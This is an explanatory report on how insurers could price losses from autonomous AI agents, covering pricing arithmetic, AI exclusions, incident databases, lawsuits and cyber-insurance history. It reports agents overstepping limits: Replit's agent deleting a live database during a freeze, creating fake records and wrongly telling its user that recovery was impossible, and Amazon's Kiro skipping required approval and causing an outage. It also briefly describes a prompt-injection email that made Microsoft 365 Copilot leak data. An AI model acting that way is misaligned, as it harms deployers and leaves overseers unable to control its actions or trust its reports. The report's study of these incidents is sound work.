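# What loss data would be needed to price harms from autonomous AI agents

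## How insurers turn past losses into a price

An insurance customer pays a fixed sum now, the premium, and the insurer covers certain losses later. The insurer has to set the premium before it knows what the losses will be. Its statisticians, called actuaries, normally calculate it from what similar customers lost in earlier years. They have decades of records on car crashes and house fires but almost none on losses caused by AI agents, although businesses already let agents change live databases, send payments and deal with customers.

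An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps and acts through software tools, with little or no human review of each step. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) classes a system as an agent if it makes lasting changes to something outside itself. A chatbot's bad advice causes a loss only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can send the money itself. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and is often a different firm from the agent's developer and from the provider of the underlying language model.

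Some losses fall on the deployer. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a business's live database, despite instructions to make no changes, and created about 4,000 fake records. In early 2026 an open-source agent, OpenClaw, deleted the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, uses this case to show how fast and irreversible such a loss can be. Other losses fall on outsiders, who may demand compensation; insurers call this liability. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* describes a 2026 case in which agents run by OpenAI caused a loss at another AI company, Hugging Face.

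The Replit case comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of this market by people whose employers gain if businesses decide that agents need special cover. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which provides standards, audits and liability cover for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

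Trout and colleagues also list Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Zhu's test would exclude this loss because the chatbot only talked. Anyone counting agent losses has to decide first whether to include such cases, because the total is so small that a few of them would change it noticeably.

### From claims to a premium

The policy is the contract that sets out which events the insurer will pay for. A claim is the policyholder's request for payment after a loss. Most policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, and a limit, the most that the insurer will pay. With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, a loss of $300,000 costs the insurer $275,000, and a loss of $5 million costs it $1 million. An insurer's files therefore record what it paid, which can be far less than the event cost, and they may omit losses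 below the deductible.

To turn claims into a price, an actuary first divides them by the exposure, which is the amount of insured activity over which the losses occurred, such as miles driven, sales, or years of cover. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the cost of a loss. The actuary multiplies frequency by average severity to get the pure premium, the expected loss per unit of exposure before the insurer adds its own costs.

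Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 firms for two years each (2,000 firm-years) and paid 40 claims averaging $75,000, and that 35% of every premium goes to expenses and profit.

- Frequency: 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 claims per firm-year
- Pure premium: 0.02 × $75,000 = $1,500 per firm-year
- Price: $1,500 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = about $2,308

The last step divides because the 35% for expenses and profit is a share of the final price. Adding 35% to $1,500 would give a price of $2,025, and after expenses and profit only $1,316 would remain to pay $1,500 in claims.

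A single large claim can change an average like this substantially. The 40 claims total $3 million, so one more claim of $3 million would double the pure premium to $3,000. If the policies capped each payment at $1 million, the same loss would raise it only to $2,000. This is one reason insurers facing an unfamiliar risk start with low limits.

The losses an insurer knows about keep growing after the policy year ends, because some policyholders report late and lawsuits take years to settle. Actuaries call this growth loss development. If the insurer in the example knew of only $1.2 million in losses when it first calculated its price, it would get a pure premium of $600 and charge $923, which is 60% too little. In an established line of business, the actuary corrects for this using the growth in losses from earlier years. If those losses typically ended at two and a half times their first-year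 figure, the actuary adjusts $1.2 million to $3 million, which gives the right price.

### Which inputs are missing for agents

An insurer entering this market can be fairly sure of only one number in that example, the 35%, because it knows its own costs.

Exposure is hard to measure for AI agents. An insurer can count firm-years of cover, as it can for other risks, but a firm-year is a poor unit when one firm has an agent that sorts documents and another has many agents handling refunds all day. Trout and colleagues call company size and revenue crude proxies and prefer direct measurements of AI usage, which insurers do not yet routinely have.

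Trout and colleagues report that public databases of AI incidents, an obvious source of data on severity, rarely if ever include the exact cost in dollars. Insurers can estimate some costs from similar losses caused by people. For example, a leak of customer records probably costs much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. This works less well for losses with no close human equivalent.

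Frequency is harder to estimate, because it requires both a count of claims and a matching measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues cite some 800 AI-related lawsuits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% on the year before. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Neither figure separates agents from chatbots and image generators, and neither comes with the number of firm-years over which the lawsuits or losses occurred. The frequency of lawsuits could even have fallen, if AI use grew by more than 140%.

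Insurers also lack data on loss development for agents. They can't tell how much first-year losses tend to grow until they have tracked losses from some earlier years over time. Agent claims may also be slow to settle. Li points out that, in the incidents so far, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

The pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose has the same structure as the worked example. They multiply severity, probability and exposure, adjust for the type of system, the sector and the chance of many simultaneous losses, and divide by one minus the profit margin. Unlike the worked example, they would estimate the probability from tests of the agent until claims data mature. Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance, already says it can do without past claims data. Its chief executive told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*,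 that the company can project the probability of a model failing. Even if it can, a failure may not lead to a claim, because someone may catch the error or restore the backup, or the cost may stay below the deductible. Tests of the model don't measure how often these things happen.

### Where cover stands in late 2026

Most insurance coverage for agent losses is unintended. A policy that neither names nor excludes AI may still cover a loss that AI causes, which the industry calls silent coverage. Most of this coverage comes from three kinds of business policy. Cyber policies cover losses such as data breaches and system outages. Professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions, cover negligent work and bad advice. Commercial general liability policies cover injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The insurer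 Chubb argues in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that AI mostly multiplies perils already insured, so a chatbot leaking personal data is still a privacy incident, and wrong advice from a model may still be an errors and omissions loss.

Trout and colleagues put the silent share at over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk as of March 2026. That figure is best treated as a rough estimate. They also quote the complaint that insurers' portfolio managers "have no data" on how exposed they are to AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate an exact share of a quantity that insurers don't measure. Still, it seems right that most of the exposure is silent, given how small the alternative is.

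A policy that does not mention AI may still not pay for harm an agent causes. Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins or stolen credentials. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that an agent can do damage with access its deployer deliberately gave it, so there may be no security event and the parties may dispute whether the policy applies.

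Insurers have begun to end the silence by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most US general liability insurers build. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are amendments that an insurer can attach to a policy:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
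- CG 40 48 removes personal and advertising injury only.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products sold and jobs completed.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the independent insurance agents' association Big "I", gives the exclusions' shared definition of generative AI. It covers any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce its own content, such as text, images or code. Today's agents run on language models, so they fall under it. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups systems that return text with systems that act, even though their risks are quite different. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. A builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could find a later claim excluded, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause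 that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own, such as W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

Insurers reasonably worry that a single AI fault could lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, said that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance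 Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Nobody has published a figure for how many policies now carry one of these forms. The best count is of state-level filing records, and it comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that itself sells insurance. Rosanes (2026) reports that it found 4,078 records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The records cover every state except Minnesota. US insurers generally have to file a form with a state's regulator before using it there, so a filing shows only that an insurer may use an exclusion, and one insurer filing one form in forty states can account for forty records. The headline of Rosanes's article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes beyond the evidence because it treats the 2,369 records as policies. The true number of policies could be much higher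 or much lower. Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

The filings do show that insurers intend to exclude AI-related losses. Rosanes names AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley as large insurers that had filed either the ISO forms or similar wording of their own by April. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a press report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage. Insurers will have no paid claims on file for the losses they exclude.

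Affirmative coverage, which expressly covers AI losses, is growing from a very small base. Leading cyber insurers now add wording to existing policies to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, though Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that they often cap AI losses far below the policy's headline limit. Specialists sell standalone policies. Armilla AI, which launched its policy in April 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, advertises limits of up to $25 million. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, offers US companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. Trout and colleagues found standalone limits of up to $50 million and judge that the largest companies will want ten to a hundred times as much.

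These policies also mostly cover harm to third parties rather than the deployer's own losses. Armilla's first product covered third-party liability, and the list of covered losses that Testudo published before its launch includes only harm to others, namely financial loss, injury, and damage to property or data. If an agent wiped its deployer's database, the deployer would probably have to claim on its cyber policy, and the insurer might not accept a deletion with no intruder as a covered event.

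As of early December 2026, no published case appears to show an insurer paying a claim for something an AI agent did. No claim or payment has become public from the Hugging Face incident. Insurers may well have made some payments that went unreported, since they seldom publicise individual claims and the records of a payment under a silent policy need not identify AI as the cause. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that traditional insurers are already paying out on generative AI in this way. He has a rival product to sell, he gave no amounts, and he was speaking of generative AI in general. If he is right, part of the missing claims history already exists in files that nobody has labelled as AI-related.

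## What a loss record must contain and what AI incident databases hold

Allianz Commercial has also warned that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure, because other AI losses fall under cyber, liability, and directors' and officers' policies, the last of which cover managers sued over their decisions (Rosanes, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, 2026). The claim files for those losses give amounts but may not mention AI. Every entry in the public databases of AI incidents involves AI, but hardly any gives an amount.

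An actuary needs loss records that each tie one event to its cost, date, cause, insured party and exposure. No public collection of such records appears to exist for AI agents. AI incident databases are the nearest substitute, but an actuary could use very few of their thousands of entries.

### Incidents, near misses and losses

If a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and doesn't restrict the amounts or accounts, that is a hazard, a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. If a security researcher uses test money to show that a forged invoice makes the agent pay the wrong account, the researcher has demonstrated a vulnerability. If the agent sends $80,000 to a fraudster and the bank blocks the transfer, the company has had a near miss. If the transfer goes through, the company has had an incident, and its loss is the part of the $80,000 it can't recover, plus the cost of investigating.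 An unpaid supplier might then sue, but a lawsuit is only a demand for money. The company may win, settle or lose, and will have to pay its lawyers in any case.

Only losses belong in the pure premium. Near misses and vulnerabilities can show an insurer which safeguards to ask for, but an actuary who counts them as losses will overestimate frequency. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, so it should not be counted as a loss. It would be easy to count it by mistake, because a paper about the attack has "real-world" in its title.

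Other losses are never recognized as incidents. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong answers instead of crashing. If an agent slightly underprices a shop's goods for six months, the shop loses money, but the owner may blame a slow season.

### What each field is for

Trout and colleagues say a comprehensive incident database should contain a summary of each incident, the system's type and version, whether it was in live use, the type of harm, estimated losses, the parties, root causes, forensic material such as logs of the agent's actions, and basic details such as dates and places. Such a database would be a great improvement on what exists. An insurer would still need a few things not on the list, such as the date the policyholder reported the loss and the amount of insured activity behind it.

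An actuary can measure loss development if each record has both an event date and a reporting date. If an insurer receives ten claims for 2026 events by the end of that year and five more during 2027, the actuary can see from the dates that a third of the claims arrived late.

An actuary needs the system and model version to judge whether an old loss is still relevant, because the developer may since have fixed the fault or replaced the model with one that fails in other ways.

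An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 outage involving Kiro, an AI agent made by Amazon. Kiro was working on a bug fix with the high-level permissions of an engineer, and it skipped the two-person approval that changes to live systems normally need. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. To set a discount for firms that restrict their agents' access, an insurer would need to know the permissions of both the agents that failed and those that didn't.

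The type of harm affects which insurance policy pays and how soon anyone knows the cost. A firm can usually price a deleted database within weeks, while an injury claim may take years to resolve in court.

The record needs two figures for a claim's cost, the amount paid so far and the reserve, which is what the insurer has set aside for payments it still expects to make. A claim with $50,000 paid and $200,000 in reserve counts as $250,000. If the actuary leaves out reserves, recent years will look cheap because their claims are still open. The actuary subtracts recoveries, such as a refund from the software company or money from whoever was at fault, from the total. The record should also give the deductible and limit, so that an insurer with different terms can adjust the figures.

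Naming the insured party prevents confusion when one event leads to several claims. In the Kiro case, the people who lost service had never used the agent. If their insurers and the deployer's insurer each filed a record, someone would have to work out that all the records described losses from the same failure.

Finally, the record must link losses to exposure, meaning how many similar policies the insurer had in force, or how much work similar agents did, over the same period. Exposure includes policies and agents with no losses, which an incident database leaves out because it records only incidents.

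### The Replit deletion as a loss record

The Replit case is one of the best-documented agent failures, so it is a fair test of these fields. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes ordered by the business's founder, Jason Lemkin. According to Wang and colleagues, he learned of the deletion only afterwards, when the agent reported: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because Lemkin had given it a coding task but did not approve each command. Lemkin wrote at the time that a rollback had restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

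| Field | What is public |
|---|---|
| Date of event | July 2025 |
| Date reported to an insurer | Blank |
| System and version | Replit's coding agent; model version unclear |
| Permissions | Could run destructive commands on live data without approval; full list blank |
| Type of harm | Deleted data, about 4,000 fake records |
| Cause | No attacker; why the agent broke the freeze is unclear |
| Amount paid and reserved | Blank |
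| Recovery | Data restored, by Lemkin's account; value blank |
| Insured party | Lemkin's business; any policy unknown |
| Exposure | Blank |

The press coverage gives a good idea of what happened but almost no information that would help set a price, and the amount of coverage a loss gets is a poor guide to its severity. Because the data was restored, the cost may have been mostly staff time and could easily have fallen below a $25,000 deductible. If so, the most famous loss in this field would not appear in an insurer's payment records even if Lemkin's business had been fully insured.

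### What the general databases count

Researchers who study AI failures mostly use four public databases. Kumar and colleagues compare what one entry represents in each and where the entries come from. The database sizes in the table below come from Wang and colleagues, who copied two of the databases on June 17, 2026, and from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

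| Collection | What one entry is | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An incident, with the reports about it grouped together | Press reports and public submissions | 1,505 |
| AIAAIC repository | An incident or a controversy | Public sources, selected by hand | 2,249 |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | An incident or a hazard | News articles, clustered by event | 7,027 in one research dataset |
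| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with extra labels | The AIID | No events of its own |

Adding these numbers together would count some incidents more than once, because the MIT tracker re-labels incidents already in the AIID and the other three databases overlap. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD without removing duplicates between them. That is defensible for their study of how organisations respond to AI failures, but it would be a serious error in a count of losses.

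The OECD monitor is the largest, partly because its criteria for inclusion are loose. OECD's *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026) is an entry with an AI-written summary of a Verisk study, which found that 36% of US consumers would be willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. This is a survey result, so it has no victim, event date or loss amount.

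The AIID requires an actual event, but it too covers far more than agents. One entry on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The news site Cybernews analysed all 346 incidents that the AIID logged in 2025 and found that 179 involved deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), according to TechRound (2026). The AI Incident Database (2026) again put scams with synthetic media in first place in its round-up for February to April this year. According to the same round-up, its agent and cybersecurity categories overlap, and the editors sort such cases by whether they look more like an ordinary failure or an attack. That judgement could determine whether a cyber policy covers the loss.

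An incident's AIID number is also a poor guide to when it happened. The AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July, but the first of them, in which an internal agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who shouldn't have seen it, dates from March 18. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some events in an earlier batch surfaced late or waited for processing. An analyst can sort by event date, but then the latest months will always show too few incidents.

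Trout and colleagues explain in an appendix that press coverage distorts the counts in two directions. When AI is in the news, journalists report more of its failures, so incidents seem to rise along with usage. As AI becomes routine, each failure becomes less newsworthy and more of them go unreported. They suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect. Popchanovska and colleagues add that companies usually keep engineering fixes and monitoring changes in internal records, whereas lawsuits and regulators' orders tend to become public, so a failure that a deployer fixes by quietly restoring a backup doesn't appear in any of these databases.

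AI developers publish their own figures, such as the number of accounts they have banned, but these are no better for pricing. Trout and colleagues note that the numbers rise when a company invests more in detection, and that they mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented.

### How much the databases miss

Wang and colleagues give a rare measure of how incomplete the databases are, even for events that reached the press. They found 20 incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in AIID with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both databases, or 20% of the 30 different incidents.

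Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both databases missed. AIAAIC includes 6 of the AIID's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If it includes 37.5% of all such incidents, its 20 would imply a total of about 53, of which 23 appear in neither database. This is only an illustration, because the numbers are tiny and the method assumes that each database collects incidents independently. Both depend on the press and tend to include the same prominent stories, which makes 53 too low. They may also list the same event under different titles, which would hide some of the overlap and could make 53 too high. The estimate excludes events that nobody made public.

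Picking out the agent cases is also hard. Wang and colleagues searched all 3,754 records in the two databases by product name, by the label "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates and checking the sources, they had 695 incidents. They then reviewed a random sample of 280 records that the search had not matched and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

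Wang and colleagues' count of 695 would be far too high for an insurer that covers only agents in the narrow sense. They were studying how failures change with autonomy, so they deliberately included systems with very little of it. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in 2023.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for agents and published it in September 2026. Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The company benefits if agents look dangerous, but Kumar and colleagues make cautious claims, and their main findings make the public record look less alarming.

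The team searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. They flagged pairs as possible duplicates if they shared identifiers, sources or quotations, had matching vendors and dates, or had similar titles, and a curator checked each proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Counting the raw candidates would have overstated the number of records by 24%. Every record has a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads that had no such support.

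Each record then includes who or what acted. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In most of the others, someone attacked the AI system or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 336 involved generative AI and 44 involved physical autonomous systems. The 336 generative AI records are the closest match to the agents whose risks insurers are now trying to price.

Harm was realised in 81 of those 336 records (24%), meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. In the other 255, someone showed that harm was possible, or an attack or failure did no damage. The share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

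| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| All | 336 | 81 (24%) |

In a responsible disclosure, whoever found the flaw reported it so the vendor could fix it. These reports and research demonstrations make up 72% of the 336 records but include only three cases of harm. The pattern is similar in the full catalogue of 487. Harm was realised in 92 of the 110 cases in the wild and 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, but in only 2 of the 199 responsible disclosures and 3 of the 86 demonstrations.

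The 24% therefore mostly reflects how much security researchers publish. If they released another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 19% even if no agent became safer. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Kumar and colleagues show that the share rises to 31% without that site, and to 40% without the ten largest publishers.

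The registry deliberately omits estimates of failure rates. It has no measure of exposure, such as the number of agents in use or tasks completed. Its records are also a biased selection, because companies with good disclosure programmes show up more often and people seldom report that a safeguard worked. A single record could also correspond to one insurance claim or thousands. A malware campaign gets one record however many victims it has, and one recorded research demonstration involved more than 30,000 downloads.

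The registry's figures on autonomy can't support a surcharge for fully autonomous agents. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But researchers have mostly tested the less autonomous systems, and their tests rarely harm anyone, so those groups contain many harmless records. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of disclosure types, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the pattern largely disappeared. Some of the underlying groups have only one or two records, so the recalculation doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless.

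Most of the fields that an actuary would want are also empty. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources contained any indication of it. They also left out what the agent had authority to do and whether the damage was reversible. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records, including the Replit one. In 390 of them, the source has no information on how any safeguard performed. In 113, it is debatable whether the agent acted. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

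Insurers can still use the registry as a source of scenarios. The 34 harmful failures with no attacker are particularly relevant because a cyber policy written for break-ins might not pay for them. An insurer can use these cases to decide what to ask a customer and which policy wording to clarify, but it can't set a price from 34 cases over several years without data on costs or exposure.

### Lawsuits as a second record

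Court filings have some advantages over press reports. They include dates and named parties, and someone considered the harm serious enough to pay a lawyer. But they appear later, and Trout and colleagues note that many suits settle out of court, which usually leaves no public figure for the cost.

A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with MIT and Testudo found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). New filings rose by 59% in 2024 and by 137% in 2025. Testudo sells insurance against this kind of lawsuit, so it has a commercial interest in the trend.

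Trout and colleagues got a much smaller number from George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation. They began with 415 entries and removed four duplicates, including a defamation suit against OpenAI listed under both state and federal court. A deliberately broad keyword search then found 217 cases involving generative AI, chatbots or agents, 173 of them from 2023 to 2025. The slight difference in periods can't explain most of the gap between 173 and 700, so the two teams must have used different sources or different definitions of an AI-related lawsuit. An insurer that based its claim frequency on the larger count would get a price several times higher than if it used the smaller one.

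Few of these lawsuits concern agents. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky (also a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*) and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares incidents with lawsuits. Hinton (2026) reports its main figures in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 generative AI incidents in the AIID, 599 (84%) were misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover every other kind of generative AI harm, including all the harm done by agents. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that insurance brokers' clients, who mostly use AI rather than develop it, barely appear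 in the data.

*Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions with the categories that researchers use for AI incidents and found a similar mismatch. An incident in which an agent deletes data would most naturally fall under AI system safety, failures and limitations. That category contained 261 incidents, or 26% of the total, but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents, while similar topics made up under 5% of opinions. The study includes only cases in which a judge wrote an opinion, so it misses disputes that settle early. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could estimate agent losses from a record that lacks the most relevant category.

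The few amounts that become public are unrepresentative. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion over copyright infringement, the largest copyright settlement in history. Even if the other 248 of RAND's 249 lawsuits cost nothing, that settlement alone would bring the mean to about $6 million. That mean would be useless for pricing the risk of an agent that handles refunds, because the dispute was about books used in training.

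The mix of lawsuits may be starting to change. Carolino (2026), in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment*, reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation moving from how companies build AI systems to how those systems behave in use. This shift would make future filings more relevant to deployers, but it would also make existing filings a worse guide to future litigation.

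Lawsuits will probably never be a good source of data on losses like the Replit deletion. When an agent damages its own deployer's data, the obvious party to sue is the company that supplied the agent. According to the Gallagher Re study, AI vendors' standard contracts typically cap their liability at twelve months of fees and contain no performance guarantees. A small firm with a cheap subscription could therefore lose a lot of data and gain almost nothing by suing.

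## How cyber insurance got its loss data

Insurers began selling cyber cover in the late 1990s with almost no loss records, much as they are now starting to do with AI agents. They built up claims data as they went. Two decades later, ransomware losses still surprised many insurers, because criminals had changed their methods and old claims were a poor guide to new ones.

### Prices without claims

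Ty Sagalow, at the insurer AIG, wanted to cover the income a business loses when attackers flood its website with traffic until it stops working. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes him describing his team's pricing as "a complete guess." The team assumed that a client could prove its lost income as it would after a fire, then asked technology executives how such an attack would compare with a fire in frequency and recovery time.

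Insurers guessed at prices, and AIG's guess was reportedly profitable. Around 2000, it reportedly sold $100 million of cover at a loss ratio of 11%, meaning it spent 11 cents of each premium dollar on claims. Insurers limited the damage from bad guesses by selling few policies with low limits, and they saw the sales partly as a way to collect claims data. They disagreed about what they were insuring. A Chubb executive expected cyber policies to cover claims over material that companies published online, but lawsuits over stolen personal data became the main source of claims.

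US states require many insurers to file their price formulas, so the reasoning behind later prices is public. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues read 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained its prices to the regulator. Some insurers used outside surveys, some relied on their underwriters' experience, and some appear to have guessed. Others copied competitors or borrowed from another line of insurance. One reported that it had not had a claim in three years. Another took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans, because the limits were similar and it expected claims to develop similarly.

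When insurers copy each other, similar prices are weak evidence that any of them is right. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) tried to infer cyber losses from 6,828 prices in 26 insurers' Californian filings. Their method can recover only what the insurers expected to lose, and Woods and colleagues accept that those expectations may have been far from actual losses.

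Of the 69 price schedules that Romanosky and colleagues found, 19 charged a flat rate. Their slides on the study, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, give an example for computer attacks. The insurer multiplied a frequency of 0.20% by a severity of $49,800 to get an expected loss of $99.60, then allowed 35% of the premium for expenses and profit and charged $153. Established lines of insurance use the same arithmetic, but the 0.20% is the weak point here because it came from industry and academic reports rather than the insurer's own claims.

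The other 50 schedules started from a base rate that usually rose with the customer's revenue or assets. In one, a firm with assets of $100 million to $250 million paid $7,000 for $1 million of cover. For $10 million of cover, the insurer multiplied this by only 4.786, to $33,502, presumably because it expected few losses to get that large. Insurers then adjusted the price for factors such as industry, claims history and, in 39 schedules, the customer's answers to security questions. Most questionnaires contained detailed questions about the sensitive data a customer held but little about its technical infrastructure, which made sense as long as stolen records caused most of the claims.

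Less of this reasoning is public today. "Surplus lines" insurers, which don't have to file their prices in the same way, now write nearly two-thirds of US cyber premiums, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026).

### What the breach laws revealed

California's SB 1386, which took effect in 2003, required organisations to tell residents when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. By 2007, more than half the states had similar laws. The public record of breaches grew to include the theft of 45.6 million payment card numbers from the retailer TJX and more than 100 million from the payment processor Heartland. Projects such as the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected these reports into databases, which let researchers estimate how many breaches to expect nationwide each year and how large they would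 be.

Woods and colleagues list five studies that fitted statistical distributions to the size of breaches in these databases. All five measured size by the number of records, not in dollars. The best-known way to convert records into money was to use the average cost per record from a Ponemon Institute survey, which covered only firms that had detected a breach.

Like today's AI incident databases, these databases had no measure of exposure. They also left out many expensive events, because the laws concerned only personal data. A company that lost a week's production to a computer virus, or wired money to a fraudster, did not have to report the loss unless someone had also taken personal data.

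Trout and colleagues recommend the breach laws as a template for compulsory reporting of AI incidents, but the template would need substantial changes. A law like SB 1386 would probably not have required notice of the Replit deletion, because no outsider is known to have obtained the data. Even for incidents that qualify, notices that omitted the cost would leave insurers with the same problem they had with data breaches.

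### Databases, claims studies and a late pool

Commercial databases added dollar amounts, but for relatively few incidents. Woods and colleagues describe an earlier study by Romanosky that used a proprietary collection of about 15,000 incidents. The study divided the number of incidents in each industry by the census count of firms to get a frequency, but this grouped giant retailers with independent bookshops. Its model of incident costs used only 265 observations.

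The choice of database could greatly change an estimate of the mean cyber loss. Three studies of databases of operational losses, mostly at larger companies, found means of $41 million, $43 million and $66 million, all more than ten times the mean in Romanosky's study. The medians were between $1.5 million and $4.7 million, so a few huge losses were pulling up the means. An insurer that used one of these means as the average loss per incident for small firms would have charged them far too much.

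Verisk, whose ISO unit now drafts the AI exclusions, described at a Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) seminar how it estimated the frequency and severity of cyber losses. It merged several datasets, with more than 60,000 unique incidents, and matched them to exposure data. It also used rating plans that insurers had already filed, some of which presumably contained the guesses described above.

The VERIS Community Database is free and uses a standard vocabulary for who caused an incident, what they did and what they affected. It is good for checking which kinds of loss occur. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) designed a method for pricing agent losses from logs of the agent's actions. They checked their loss categories against 10,037 VERIS incidents but had to take their dollar amounts from 31 public cases. They present the results as a way to compare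 pricing policies, not as final insurance rates. Standard categories may also not predict losses well. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* reports on research that tested how well the common ones forecast future losses, and the results challenged assumptions in cyber risk modelling.

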